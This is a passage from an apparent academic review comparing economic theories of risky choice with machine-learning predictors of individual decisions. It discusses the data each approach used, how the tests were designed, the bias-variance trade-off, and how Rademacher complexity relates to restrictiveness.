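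Giving no coupons earned an estimated $5.50 per 100 customers, and giving everyone a coupon earned $6.45. The table shows what several targeting policies earned. Lasso is a regression that shrinks less useful coefficients to zero, and XGBoost builds a sequence of trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

| Model | 5 demographic variables | 15 demographic variables | 15 demographic variables and purchase history |
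|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, same parameters for everyone | $5.74 | $5.77 | $7.14 |
| Lasso | $5.77 | $6.53 | $7.27 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | $5.87 | $6.35 | $7.41 |
| Random forest | $5.24 | $5.60 | $6.33 |
| XGBoost | $5.42 | $5.50 | $7.17 |

With five demographic variables, every machine-learning policy did worse than sending everyone a coupon. Adding ten more variables, including age, education and the number of cats, dogs and televisions, helped somewhat. Adding eleven summaries of past purchases helped much more. When Smith and colleagues removed the demographics and kept only the purchase summaries, the neural network's profit rose slightly, to $7.53.

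A hierarchical logit model also earned $7.53, with only the five basic demographic variables as customer characteristics. It estimates separate parameters for each household from that household's own purchases, while pulling them toward the population's (partial pooling). Because the estimation uses the purchase history directly, the analyst doesn't have to choose how to summarize it. Standard errors of about $0.40 to $0.50 leave the ranking of the best models uncertain.

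The summaries in the table were calculated from the same 15 months as the models' training data, so information could leak between the parts of the data used to tune the models. Calculating the summaries from the previous year instead lowered most profits slightly. The neural network's profit fell to $7.11, still above the $6.45 for a universal coupon, but XGBoost's fell to $6.30.

The study also found that predictive accuracy had almost no correlation with profit. Across all the models, the correlation between profit and the average probability that a model gave to the household's actual choice was −0.08. The correlation between profit and the log-likelihood, another standard measure of fit, was 0.08. The random forest with five demographic variables gave actual choices the highest average probability, 0.941, but its coupons earned less than offering none.

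This can happen because households bought no mayonnaise on 96% of trips. A model can predict nearly all of those trips correctly and still not identify whose behaviour a coupon would change. If a jar costs $2 to supply, the profit is $2.79 at the regular price and $1.00 at the discount, so a coupon raises profit only if it makes the household at least 2.8 times as likely to buy. Information about a person can therefore be valuable for a decision even when it barely changes overall accuracy, which ranged only from 0.925 to 0.941 in this study.

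### Learned vectors for each person

An analyst who summarizes a person's past choices has to guess which aspects matter. In *Learning to Represent Individual Differences for Choice Decision Making* (2025; first presented at a workshop in 2022), Chen, Weng and colleagues instead let a network learn how to describe each person. Their data contain 77,120 choices by 1,205 people, who each chose between two gambles 64 times. The prizes went either to the participant or to another person, and some gambles involved losses.

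The Beh2vec network gives each person a vector of 200 numbers. Other versions use 11 demographic attributes instead of a personal identifier, or answers to open questions such as "what topics are you most interested in?". For the open answers, an existing language tool converts each word or phrase into a vector, and the network receives the average of these vectors. The team trained the models on 80% of the choices and tested them on the rest.

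| Accuracy on held-out choices | Gambles only | With identifier | With demographics | With text answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 70.0% | 61.8% | 71.5% | 67.4% |
| Ordinary neural network | 70.1% | 69.8% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| Beh2vec | – | 73.4% | 73.5% | 75.7% |

The same identifier lowered the random forest's accuracy by eight percentage points but raised the neural network's by three when the network had a layer for learning vectors. Chen and colleagues attribute the forest's decline to overfitting, since it was 99% accurate on the training data. A forest can use an identifier and a description of the gamble to isolate and memorise almost every individual choice. An analyst who tried only the forest might have concluded that people hardly differ.

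Text answers gave the best result, but this does not show that an interest in politics or sport predicts attitudes to risk. The team divided individual choices rather than participants between the training and test data, so nearly everyone had choices in both. Six topics in a participant's own words are often unique, as is a combination of 11 demographic attributes. The network could use either to identify the person and learn their habits from their other choices. This may also be why demographics did as well as identifiers here, unlike in Ellis's study.

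If the text answers still improved predictions for participants whose choices were all left out of training, they would contain real information about risk attitudes. Another check is to give each participant someone else's answers in both training and testing. If accuracy stayed the same, the text would be working only as a label for each participant. The text version beat the identifier version by 2.3 points, so the content of the answers may help, but the two networks also differ in their layers.

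A behavioural model with four parameters for each person, two for attitudes to risk and two for the weight on prizes to oneself and to others, reached 74.9%. The team estimated everyone's parameters jointly, so each person's estimates also drew on the group's. This model used only the identifier and the choices, and it did better than the learned vectors, which used the same information. One likely reason is that the network had to estimate 200 numbers per person from about 51 training choices, while the behavioural model had to estimate only four. The text-based network did better than the behavioural model overall, at 75.7%, mainly because of gambles with losses, where it scored 74.8% and the behavioural model 72.6%.

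For newcomers, the team suggests adding a vector and fitting it while the rest of the network stays fixed, with artificial choices generated to supply more data. In a preliminary test with 10,000 training choices, replacing half of the real choices with artificial ones reduced accuracy from 67.2% to 64.5%. With 50,000 choices, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 68.7%. Artificial choices can help a network learn how people in general respond to gambles, but they add no information about a newcomer unless the generator already has some of that person's answers.

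### Bodily signals and eye movements

Demographics, identifiers and past choices all describe how a person differs from others. Measurements taken just before a decision might also explain why the same person accepts a gamble on one occasion and rejects it on another. Mueller, Ring and Fischer tested this in *Excited and aroused* with 44 laboratory participants, who each accepted or rejected 200 gambles with equal chances of a gain and a loss.

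Participants looked at each gamble for three seconds before they could respond. During that time, the researchers recorded their eye movements, pupil size, skin conductance, pulse, breathing and finger temperature. They then trained several types of model on different sets of inputs and tested them on 1,688 held-out choices.

| Inputs, in addition to a dummy for each participant | Best accuracy |
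|---|---|
| Bodily signals | 62% |
| Eye movements | 63% |
| Gamble, personal characteristics and past gambling | 87% |
| All of these | 87% |

For comparison, predicting that people reject every gamble was right 52% of the time, and predicting that they accept any gamble whose average payout is not negative was right 66%. Signals alone did worse than this second rule, which ignores differences between people. Even the 62% may depend heavily on the dummies, because some participants accepted far more gambles than others. Testing the dummies alone would have measured their contribution, but none of the four sets does this.

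Larger pupils were associated with a significantly higher chance of accepting, even in a regression that included all the other inputs. But a variable can have a statistically reliable effect and still change very few predictions, especially when it overlaps with other inputs. Pupil size and the time spent looking at each amount both varied with the amounts themselves, which the model already had as inputs. The signals of arousal also weakened as the experiment went on.

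A test of this size could have missed a gain of a percentage point or less. The task was also very simple, and the experimenter knew both possible outcomes exactly. In a shop, where the analyst may not know which products someone has noticed, eye movements could improve predictions more.

### Does machine learning's lead reflect differences between people?

A black-box learner may predict pooled data better than an economic model because the economic model has the wrong form, or only because it gives everyone the same parameters. Nagata (2025), in *On the Comparative Performance of Machine Learning and Economic Models*, argues for the second explanation. The study uses the answers of 2,939 students in 30 countries to 28 two-prize lotteries. Most models received only the lottery, but two networks also received a learned vector of 32 numbers for each student.

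| Model | Mean squared error without identifiers | Mean squared error with identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 19.85 | – |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 15.87 | Not fitted |
| Rank-dependent utility, weighting learned by a network | 16.63 | 14.93 |
| Neural network | 15.81 | 10.28 |
| Random forest | 14.81 | Not fitted |

Rank-dependent utility is a simpler model related to prospect theory, and here it weights probabilities the same way for gains and losses. Adding student identifiers reduced the neural network's error by 35%, from 15.81 to 10.28. That reduction of 5.53 is about five times the 1.06 difference in error between prospect theory and the random forest. The students clearly differ in lasting ways, and a model with one set of parameters misses most of those differences.

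But those differences cannot directly explain the gap of 1.06, because neither the random forest nor prospect theory received any information about the student. For a rule f that uses only the lottery, the expected squared error is

Var(y | x) + (m(x) − f(x))²

Differences between people are part of the first term, which is the same for every such rule, so the random forest can do better than the other rules only by coming closer to m(x), the average answer. With 28 lotteries and more than 2,000 training answers to each, it can reproduce the average for every lottery. This probably explains why two other tree-based methods had the same error, 14.81. It also means the forest's lead might not carry over to lotteries outside the 28.

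Differences between people can still matter indirectly, by changing the shape of the average. Suppose half the population follows expected utility with α = 0.5 and the other half with α = 1. The two groups value a 50% chance of 100 at 25 and 50, which averages 37.5. A single α of about 0.71 reproduces that average. For a 10% chance of 100, the groups' values are 1 and 10, which average 5.5, but the single α predicts about 3.8. A flexible learner would therefore predict these pooled data better than expected utility with a single α, even though expected utility describes every person perfectly. Nagata's explanation is therefore possible, but a large improvement from identifiers does not prove it.

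One item in the data may also exaggerate the gap. In 27 of the lotteries, students stated what the lottery was worth to them. In the remaining one, they named the loss that would make a 50-50 gamble between that loss and a €20 gain worth zero to them. The value to be predicted was therefore always zero, and the student's answer was among the inputs. A tree can avoid any error on this item by learning to predict zero whenever a lottery combines a gain with a loss. Prospect theory with a single loss-aversion parameter will be wrong about every student whose loss aversion differs from that value. If it typically misses by €5 on this item, its average squared error rises by 25/28, or about 0.9. An analysis without this item would show how much of the gap remains.

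The most important missing result is prospect theory with identifiers, which Nagata did not fit in the network version because the utility function was technically difficult to invert. Rank-dependent utility with identifiers is not a good substitute because it values the lottery using the same probability weighting for everyone, and only then adjusts that value for the student. It cannot describe a student who overweights small chances more than others do. Its error of 14.93, far above the free network's 10.28, could reflect this restriction rather than a failure of the theory.

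A fairer test would give two models the same learned vector for each student. The first would use a network to predict choices directly from the vector and the lottery. The second would use a network to turn the vector into that student's prospect theory parameters, then predict choices with the theory's formula. If both predicted held-out answers equally well, the theory's form would be adequate and only its parameters would need to vary between people. If the first model predicted better, it would have found regularities that the theory cannot express. Fitting prospect theory to each student separately would be simpler but less fair, because only the network can learn from similar students. If people follow different theories, as Peterson and colleagues suggest, the comparison should include more than prospect theory.

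To test the gap on pooled data separately, an analyst can fit prospect theory to each student, average the predictions for each lottery, and use that average as the prediction for everyone. This rule uses no identifiers when it predicts, so it can be compared directly with the random forest's 14.81. If the rule closed the gap, the gap would be due to the single set of parameters. The analyst should also hold out some lotteries entirely to check that the rule is not just memorising the 28 lotteries.

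*Evaluating and Extending Theories of Choice Under Risk* (Fudenberg and Puri, 2021) compares economic models with machine learning on lotteries with varying numbers of outcomes. Its most accurate economic model predicts choices nearly as accurately as machine learning. That model allows for different types of people and combines prospect theory with simplicity theory, which adds a preference for lotteries with fewer possible outcomes that prospect theory leaves out.

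## Direct comparisons on individual people

A direct comparison requires testing both kinds of predictor on the same people, with choices that neither was fitted to. Only a few studies do this, and their results differ. In some, the theory predicts better, in others it roughly ties with machine learning, and in one competition nobody beat a simple average. Much of the disagreement comes from what information each predictor was given, especially whether it included other people's answers to the problem being predicted.

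### Sorting people into types

Fudenberg and Puri tested their combination of prospect theory and simplicity theory on 201 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person gave certainty equivalents for 30 lotteries with prizes between $1 and $10. Ten of the lotteries had two possible prizes, ten had four and ten had six.

The model does not estimate separate preferences for each person. It assumes that the population contains a few types, that type c makes up a share π_c of it, and that everyone of that type has the same preference parameters θ_c. The computer looks for the values that maximise

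Σᵢ ln( Σ_c π_c · f(yᵢ; θ_c, σᵢ) )

Here yᵢ is person i's list of answers, σᵢ is the size of that person's random errors, and f is the probability density of those answers for someone of type c. The computer alternates between estimating how likely each person is to belong to each type and re-estimating each type's parameters.

The model predicted best with three types of people, which had about 92, 71 and 38 members. People in the two larger types distort probabilities mildly, and those in the smallest distort them strongly. Under the estimated parameters, the three types of people would value a lottery that pays $10 with a 50% chance and $1 otherwise at about $4.77, $4.51 and $2.81. If the chance of $10 were 5%, they would value it at $1.48, $1.30 and $1.51, so that lottery hardly helps to tell them apart.

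A few answers to more informative lotteries are enough to assign most people to a type. Suppose people's answers vary around their type's value with a standard deviation of $1.50, which is close to the typical prediction error in this study. Someone who values the 50% lottery at $3 then has a 30% chance of belonging to the smallest type, up from 19% before they answered. Four equally informative answers would raise that chance to about 71%.

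Fudenberg and Puri divided the lotteries, rather than the people, into three parts. They fitted the models on three-fifths of the lotteries, used another fifth to choose settings such as the number of types, and tested on the last fifth. They scored each model with the completeness formula, but replaced the best achievable error with the best machine-learning result.

| Model | Mean squared error on test lotteries | Score |
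|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 4.284 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 3.083 | 62% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 2.514 | 91% |
| Simplicity theory | 2.486 | 92% |
| Cumulative prospect theory with simplicity | 2.477 | 93% |
| Best machine-learning method | 2.337 | 100% |

The best machine-learning method was k-means, which sorts people into groups with similar answers. To predict someone's answer to a test lottery, it averages the rest of the group's answers to the same lottery. The economic models used no one's answers to the test lotteries and predicted from the prizes and probabilities alone. Part of the remaining 7% may therefore reflect the extra information k-means had, rather than a pattern in behaviour that the theory misses.

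Neural networks and boosted trees did worse than k-means. They could use a label for each person, but their training data didn't include answers to the test lotteries either. The networks also had only two or three hidden units, and Fudenberg and Puri think a neural network might do better with millions of observations.

The ranking of the economic models is uncertain because each test set contained only six lotteries. The differences between the best model and the next three were not statistically significant. The benefit of allowing for types is clearer. Using three types instead of one reduced the combined model's error by 20% on the lotteries used to choose settings. Gender, income and financial literacy predicted a person's type but explained little of the variation, and age, education and employment did not predict it. An analyst therefore needs some of a person's answers to identify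 their type.

### When other people's average wins

The 2018 Choice Prediction Competition gave contestants far more data on each person. It had two tracks (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019, *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*). In the first, contestants predicted average behaviour in new problems. The winner was BEAST-GB, which Plonsky and colleagues built by adding behavioural theory to machine learning. In the second track, contestants predicted the choices of particular people. The call for entries on Decision Science News named this track "Individual behavior, familiar problems" because other people had already answered the problems used in it.

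The organisers chose 30 targets at random from 240 participants at two Israeli universities. Each participant had faced 30 problems and made 25 choices in each. After the first five choices in a problem, participants saw what both options had paid each time. For each target, the organisers hid all the person's choices in five randomly selected problems. Contestants could use the target's 625 choices in the other 25 problems and the choices of at least 90 other people in each hidden problem. They predicted how often the target picked option B in each block of five choices, making 750 predictions across the 30 targets.

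None of the 12 entries beat the organisers' simplest baseline, which predicted that each target would behave like the average of the other people in the same block of the same problem.

| Forecast | Mean squared error × 100 |
|---|---|
| Average of other people | 9.399 |
| Winning entry: averages from a cross-validation procedure | 9.405 |
| A behavioural model for targets who resembled it, the average for the rest | 9.415 |
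| Organisers' factorization machine | 9.630 |
| Logistic regression with the average and the target's past behaviour | 9.706 |
| The average combined with a random forest | 9.803 |
| A tree-based regression with information about the target | 9.973 |

The factorization machine is a method from recommendation systems, which predict a user's tastes from those of other users. It gives each person i and each problem block j a short list of numbers, vᵢ and vⱼ, and predicts

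ŷ = w₀ + wᵢ + wⱼ + vᵢ·vⱼ

The terms wᵢ and wⱼ capture the person's general tendency and the average behaviour in the block. The last term, the product of the two lists, allows for people responding differently to different problems. This sort of model should benefit from 625 choices per person, but its error was about 2.5% higher than the error from using the average as the prediction.

Contestants failed despite considerable effort. In a survey after the competition, 19 people said they had tried to build a model for this track. On average, they spent 85 hours on the competition and tried 29 models, although for some of them these figures include work on the other track. Five of the 19 said they had found a model that outperformed the baselines, but no submitted entry beat the average on the hidden choices. Some of the apparent successes may have come from trying many models on the same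 data.

People may still differ considerably. If someone picks option B with a fixed probability and each choice is independent, random variation in a block of five choices adds at most 0.05 to the squared error. The squared error of the average was 0.094, so the rest must come from steady differences between people or from choices within a block that are not independent, for example when someone repeats a choice out of habit.

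Steady differences help with prediction only if they carry over from one problem to another. The individual departure bᵢ(x) can be split into two parts:

bᵢ(x) = tᵢ + sᵢ(x)

where tᵢ is the person's general tendency and sᵢ(x) is their response to this particular problem. The 25 visible problems contain information about tᵢ, but little about sᵢ(x) in a hidden problem. Feedback probably made sᵢ(x) larger. If an option has a small chance of a large prize, one participant may see the prize in the sixth round while another never sees it, and they may choose differently from then on even if they started with the same preferences.

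A long record can add little in this situation, because 625 choices may contain only about 25 independent pieces of evidence about the person. A rough calculation with invented standard deviations illustrates this. Suppose tᵢ has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across people, and a person's remaining departure in each problem, averaged over its 25 choices, has a standard deviation of about 22 points. Correcting the forecast for the person's average past departure removes a variance of 0.0025, but that average comes from only 25 problems, so its own error adds 0.05/25 = 0.002. The net gain is 0.0005, or about half a percent of the error, which a test on 30 people could not detect.

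This also makes the result compatible with Sifar and Srivastava's finding that people's own earlier answers predicted their choices better than two models that ignored individual differences. Their participants had answered the same problem before, so the earlier answer contained information about both tᵢ and sᵢ(x). In the competition, only other people had answered the problem being predicted. Certainty equivalents also seem to carry over between problems better than these repeated choices do, since three types clearly outperformed one in Fudenberg and Puri's study.

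### A close contest with about ten choices each

Peysakhovich and Naecker (2017) used much shorter records in *Using methods from machine learning to evaluate behavioral models of choice*. They collected 6,000 choices from over 600 people, an average of just under ten each, with randomised prizes and probabilities. They proposed using machine learning to estimate how much of people's behaviour any theory could explain. If a theory predicts new choices as well as a flexible machine learning model does, there may be little more that a better theory could explain.

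Some of the choices involved risk, where the person knew the probabilities, and others involved ambiguity, where the person didn't. Under risk, expected utility with probability weighting and parameters fitted to each person predicted as well as machine learning. Peysakhovich and Naecker then examined the trained machine learning models, which also looked like expected utility with probability weighting. This similarity adds to the evidence from equal accuracy, because two models can have the same error while making quite different predictions.

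Under ambiguity, two widely used economic models predicted choices less well than the machine learning algorithms. One was a linear version of maximin preferences, in which people judge an option by the least favourable probabilities they consider possible. The other was second-order expected utility, in which people average over the possible probabilities but dislike uncertainty about which ones are correct. The algorithms' success shows that choices under ambiguity followed a predictable pattern, part of which these two models did not capture.

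The tie under risk is harder to interpret. Peysakhovich and Naecker's abstract specifies that the economic model had individual-level parameters, but not whether the machine learning models were given data showing which choices came from the same person. If they were, the economic model matched a flexible competitor that had similar information. If they were not, the tie would be less favourable to the economic model, because a wrong formula or imprecise parameters would have lost it as much accuracy as it gained from being fitted to each person.

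Estimating a person's parameters from ten or fewer choices is difficult. The lotteries may have been simple enough to make up for this, but descriptions of them differ. Fudenberg and Puri call them binary, while Liang calls them binary in one place and says they have three outcomes in another.

A learner's error is also only an estimate of the best achievable error. The dataset had 6,000 choices, and a larger one might have let the learners find patterns that both approaches missed. As Liang notes, analysts can check this by varying the amount of training data and seeing whether the learner still improves as data is added.

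### Dividing a budget

In the study by Ellis, Shachar Kariv and Erkut Ozbay, nearly 1,000 people divided budgets between two accounts, each equally likely to pay out. An economic model predicted their choices better than all the machine-learning models did, so the machine-learning models clearly had not reached the lowest achievable error. The economic model's lead was larger for people whose choices were more consistent with revealed-preference tests.

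The theory is well suited to this task. Suppose someone maximises expected utility with u(z) = z^α, where α is below 1. If x₁ and x₂ are the tokens they buy in the two accounts at prices p₁ and p₂, their best choice satisfies

x₁ / x₂ = (p₂ / p₁)^(1/(1 − α))

If account 1 costs twice as much as account 2 and the person holds a fifth of their tokens in it, the ratio of tokens in account 1 to account 2 is 1/4, which gives α = 0.5. With the same α, the model predicts a ratio of 1/9, or a tenth of the tokens in account 1, when account 1 costs three times as much. It can make predictions for every other price in the same way. As α approaches zero, the person spends equal amounts on the two accounts, and as α becomes very negative, they buy nearly equal numbers of tokens. The formula therefore covers both participants in the experiment by Choi and colleagues described earlier.

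A decision tree has to learn this curve in steps. If it trains only on one person's choices, and account 1 never costs more than twice as much as account 2 in those choices, the tree makes the same prediction at a price ratio of three as at a ratio of two. A neural network can learn a smooth curve, but nothing in its design favors the right one when it has few choices to train on.

How impressive the economic model's better performance is depends on what data the machine learning models were trained on. According to Ellis's abstract, the predictions were compared "at the individual level". This phrase indicates whose choices the models predicted, but not whether the machine learning models were trained on one person's choices or many people's. The abstract also omits the number of choices per person.

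If each machine learning model was trained only on the person it predicted, the result means that a theory with few parameters predicts better from a short record of choices than a flexible model does. It would not show that the theory outperforms a model that can also use other people's choices. If the models were trained on everyone's choices with subject identifiers, the theory outperformed models that had much more information. If they were trained on everyone's choices without identifiers, the theory's advantage could come simply from being fitted to the individual. In Ellis's later study of demographics and identifiers, expected utility outperformed machine learning only among the more consistent people.

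Liang describes the same work in two ways that seem to conflict but could both be true of a single result. The introduction cites it as an example of machine learning outperforming classic economic models, and a later passage lists it among studies in which economic models are nearly complete. If the average-payout rule has an error of 27, the economic model 10.5 and the machine learning model 10, then the machine learning model outperforms the economic model, but the economic model is still 97% complete when the machine learning model's error is taken as the lowest achievable.

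However, Ellis's summary of the results rules out this explanation, because the economic model did better than every learner. On that evidence, Liang's later passage describes the study correctly, and the introduction cites the study for the opposite of what it found. A different version of the working paper could have reached a different result, but the dissertation does not support the claim in the introduction.

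### Three accounts and unknown probabilities

With two accounts, a flexible model can learn most of a person's behaviour from how they respond to one relative price. Ellis, Kariv and Ozbay extended the comparison to three accounts. This is a harder test of the theory because each choice contains two shares to predict, and a single attitude to risk has to explain both at every combination of prices.

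The economic models were nearly as complete as with two accounts but much more restrictive, meaning they ruled out far more of the behaviour people could have shown. The machine-learning models lost more completeness and gained less restrictiveness. These results are stronger evidence for the theory than a good fit with two accounts, where a flexible formula could fit many different patterns.

The three-account data probably include the Californian students from Dembo and colleagues' experiment. For those students, expected utility was almost exactly as complete as its alternatives, which agrees with Ellis's conclusion that one parameter for risk attitude is enough to describe individual behaviour in these tasks.

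The same held when participants did not know the probabilities. Completeness and restrictiveness were almost identical under risk and ambiguity, though the models did slightly better under ambiguity. Peysakhovich and Naecker, by contrast, found that economic models did poorly under ambiguity.

The two studies used different tasks and tested different theories. Ellis's conclusion is about subjective expected utility, in which people use their own estimates of the unknown probabilities. If someone treats accounts with unknown probabilities as equally likely to pay out, they will divide the budget as they would under risk, and the theory has nothing new to explain. Dislike of ambiguity may matter more when people value one ambiguous lottery at a time, particularly if the amount of missing information varies between lotteries. The results therefore don't show whether economic models generally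 fail or succeed when probabilities are unknown.

### The comparisons side by side

The table also includes Chen and colleagues' comparison of a behavioural model that has four parameters per person with a network that learned a vector for each person. "Not given" marks details that are missing from a study's abstract.

| Study | People predicted | Choices per person | Behavioural model's data | Learner's data | Held-out test | Result |
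|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peysakhovich and Naecker | Over 600 | About 10 | Individual-level parameters; training data not given | Not given | New choices; split not given | Tie under risk; learners ahead under ambiguity |
| Ellis, Kariv and Ozbay, two accounts | Nearly 1,000 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Economic model ahead of every learner |
| Ellis, Kariv and Ozbay, three accounts | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Economic models lost less completeness than learners |
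| Plonsky and colleagues, individual track | 30 | 750, of which 625 visible | Both kinds of entry could use the target's visible choices and other people's choices | Same | Five problems per person, already answered by others | No entry beat other people's average |
| Fudenberg and Puri | 201 | 30 | Everyone's answers to the training lotteries | Same, plus others' answers to the test lotteries for k-means | One-fifth of the lotteries | Best economic model reached 93% of the learner's improvement |
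| Chen and colleagues | 1,205 | 64 | Everyone's choices, with identifiers | Same | A random fifth of the choices | Behavioural model 74.9%, network 73.4% |

Chen and colleagues' result is the cleanest comparison of model forms in the table, because both models used the same choices and identifiers. The competition mainly tested whether information about the individual improves on the population average, since the best entries relied heavily on that average. Fudenberg and Puri's study falls between the two, because both methods could use everyone's training answers but only k-means could use answers to the test lotteries.

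### Few features and evenly sampled problems

One of machine learning's main strengths is finding the useful inputs among many possible ones, but laboratory problems leave little need for this. Three numbers describe a lottery with two prizes, and twelve describe any problem in the competition, not counting how many choices the person has made and whether they have seen feedback. The experimenter knows that these numbers define the problem completely, and economists have spent decades developing formulas for combining them.

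A shopper's decision may also depend on the packaging, on what is already in the cupboard or on a recipe they plan to cook. No standard theory specifies how all of these should affect the choice. A tie on two-prize lotteries is therefore weak evidence of which approach would do better with hundreds of product features, photographs or free text. But the theory's success in the laboratory shows that a flexible formula may add very little when the relevant inputs are known.

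Experimenters also make sure that the problems used for fitting resemble the ones used for testing. Fudenberg and Puri put two lotteries of each size into every fifth of their data, and the competition's organisers chose the test problems at random. An analyst outside the laboratory may have seen a customer buy only during sales and need to predict what they will buy at full price. Similar fitting and test problems probably help machine learning more than economic models. Liang reports that in transfer tests by Andrews and colleagues, black-box learners predicted better within a dataset, while economic models predicted better when the training and test lotteries differed.

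The forecast that won the competition's individual track also needs many people to have answered the same problem. Experimenters can arrange this, but Liang notes that data from outside the laboratory rarely contain many answers to each problem. Supermarket data are a partial exception, because many customers see the same price in the same week. A one-off decision, such as choosing between two job offers, has no average answer to use as the forecast, so the analyst has to predict from similar problems.

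These features make the laboratory a good place to compare formulas, provided that both sides have the same information. Fudenberg and Puri's data could support a fairer version of their test. For each person and each test lottery, an analyst could hide only that person's answer, then fit the three-type model to all the remaining answers, including other people's answers to the test lottery. If the model still did worse than k-means, a lack of information could not explain the gap, and the theory's formula would be missing something that people of the same type have in common.

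## What happens when there are few observations

A model with a few parameters often predicts better than a flexible one when data are scarce, and worse when they are plentiful. The reason becomes clear if the average squared error on new choices is split into three parts:

error = σ² + B + v/n

The irreducible noise, σ², is the variation in the answers that no model can predict. The misspecification, B, is the extra error a model would still make with unlimited data because its formula does not match behaviour exactly. The estimation variance, v/n, comes from fitting the model to only n choices. More flexible models usually have a smaller B and a larger v.

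### The crossing point

Suppose a rigid model has B = 4 and v₁ = 20. A flexible model has no misspecification, but its v₂ is 220. The noise is the same for both, so it cancels out of the comparison, and the two errors are equal when

B + v₁/n = v₂/n, which gives n = (v₂ − v₁)/B = 200/4 = 50

| Choices | Rigid model's error above the noise | Flexible model's error above the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.8 | 8.8 |
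| 50 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 4.05 | 0.55 |

Noise still affects the crossing point, because it makes parameters harder to estimate. In a linear regression with k coefficients, noise variance σ², and many more choices than coefficients, v is about kσ². The numbers above are consistent with a noise variance of 10 and models with 2 and 22 coefficients. If the noise variance doubled, both values of v would double and the crossing point would move from 50 choices to 100. With a record not much longer than 22 choices, the flexible model would do even worse than the formula implies.

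The crossing point depends even more on how good the theory is. If B were 0.4 instead of 4, the flexible model would need 500 choices to predict as well as the theory, and if B were zero, it would never predict as well. Few people give a researcher as many as 500 choices.

In the Zurich lottery data, the lookup table, which predicts the mean answer to each lottery, has no misspecification as a forecast of average behaviour on those lotteries. But answers to the same lottery have a variance of about 65, so estimating the mean from m answers adds about 65/m to the table's error. Prospect theory's misspecification adds about 2.2 to its error. Ignoring the small error in estimating the theory's parameters, the table becomes the better forecast at about 30 answers per lottery, and the researchers had about 179.

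### Few choices per person and few people

The sample size for a model fitted to one person's history is the number of choices that person has made, so recruiting more participants doesn't increase it. For a model trained on many people, the number of people usually matters more than the number of answers from each, because all of one person's answers reflect the same ways that person differs from the average.

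In the earlier example, steady differences between people have a variance of 40 and the noise in a single answer has a variance of 60. An analyst who can collect at most 100 answers to one lottery wants to predict a participant's next answer to it from either the participant's own average or the other participants' average.

| How the 100 answers are collected | Error using own average | Error using others' average |
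|---|---|---|
| 100 people, one answer each | 120 | About 101 |
| 10 people, ten answers each | 66 | About 105 |

The better predictor for a given number of answers depends on how the analyst collects them. Partial pooling helps with short records, but it also needs other people's data.

A model that has to predict choices on new problems also needs many different problems to train on. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* that this competes with the need for many participants per problem to get a stable estimate of average behaviour. That need limited how many problems the organisers of the choice prediction competitions could include.

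### Fitting coin tosses

Rademacher complexity measures how easily a model fits pure noise. Code a choice of option A as +1 and a choice of option B as −1. For each of n problems, toss a fair coin to produce a fake choice σᵢ (a random sign here, not the noise variance above), then find the version of the model that agrees best with the fake choices. The average agreement over all possible coin tosses is the empirical Rademacher complexity:

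R = E[ max over f of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ·f(xᵢ) ]

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's prediction for problem i. A model that can reproduce every sequence of choices scores 1, and a single fixed rule scores 0. For example, a model might have two versions, "always A" and "always B". With four problems there are 16 equally likely sequences. In two of them every choice is the same, so the model fits perfectly and scores 1. Eight are split three to one, where the better version scores 0.5, and six are evenly split, where both versions score 0. The average is (2 × 1 + 8 × 0.5)/16 = 0.375. With 100 problems, the same model scores only about 0.08.

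A model that can fit coin tosses well will also fit the chance patterns in a short record of real choices, so its fit to past choices is a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. Statisticians call the gap between the two the generalisation error, and they put an upper limit on it using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a type of model can fit random data.

Restrictiveness also measures how well a model fits made-up behaviour, but the behaviour has to be plausible. Ellis and Neff (2026), in *Model Complexity and Restrictiveness*, proved in October 2026 how the two measures are related. Suppose the made-up behaviour consists of random signs, and the error is one minus the average product of prediction and sign. Then

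Rademacher complexity = 1 − average error of the model's best fits

That average error is the numerator of the restrictiveness ratio, calculated on a sample of problems. The equality holds only if all the problems in the sample are different, because a rule must give the same answer each time a problem is repeated, while a coin can land differently. If the analyst knows only how many problems there will be, the two sides can still be made as close as desired, as long as no single problem has a positive probability of being drawn.

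The measures differ most when there are many observations. For models that predict one of two options, Rademacher complexity falls to zero as the sample grows if the model rules out at least one pattern of answers on every sufficiently large set of problems. This is true of expected utility in the setting that Ellis and Neff discuss, and also of Choquet expected utility, a broader theory that allows for dislike of unknown probabilities. So in the limit, Rademacher complexity cannot distinguish the two, although the broader theory permits choices that expected utility forbids. Restrictiveness can distinguish them if the analyst draws the made-up behaviour from rules that only the broader theory allows.

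With plausible rules in place of coin tosses, however, the link to generalisation error no longer comes automatically. Ellis and Neff prove a version of it under further conditions. Both the model's predictions and the made-up rules must never fall as some input rises, such as the chance of winning the larger prize. The loss must be convex in the prediction and must favour higher predictions when the true answer is higher, as squared and absolute error do. Losses must also have a finite average. Then

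generalisation error ≤ D − eₙ

The generalisation error here measures how much the model's error on n sampled problems can understate its error on all problems. It is the largest such understatement over all parameter values, averaged over samples and rules. eₙ is the average error of the model's best fits to n made-up answers. To get D, the analyst takes the two constant predictions at the ends of the scale, keeps the worse one for each setting of the other inputs, and averages its error. The worse the model fits n plausible answers, the less its error on the sample can understate its error on all problems.

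With few observations, even a very rigid model can look better than it is. In one example, a person chooses between a sure amount c and a 50% chance of 3c, with c anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. They take the gamble when c is below 1 and the sure amount otherwise. Expected utility with a power function cannot describe this pattern, because changing c multiplies all the prizes by the same number, which never changes the model's prediction. The model therefore predicts the same option every time and is wrong in half of all problems. But in a short record, one option will usually be more common by chance, and the fitted model will predict that one. Its average error on the choices it was fitted to is therefore below the true 50%: about 31% with four choices, 38% with ten and 46% with 100.

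The made-up answers in this theorem contain no noise. The bound therefore accounts for chance in which problems the analyst observed, but not for the person's inconsistency in answering them, which can be the larger concern when the record is short.

### Pretraining on a theory

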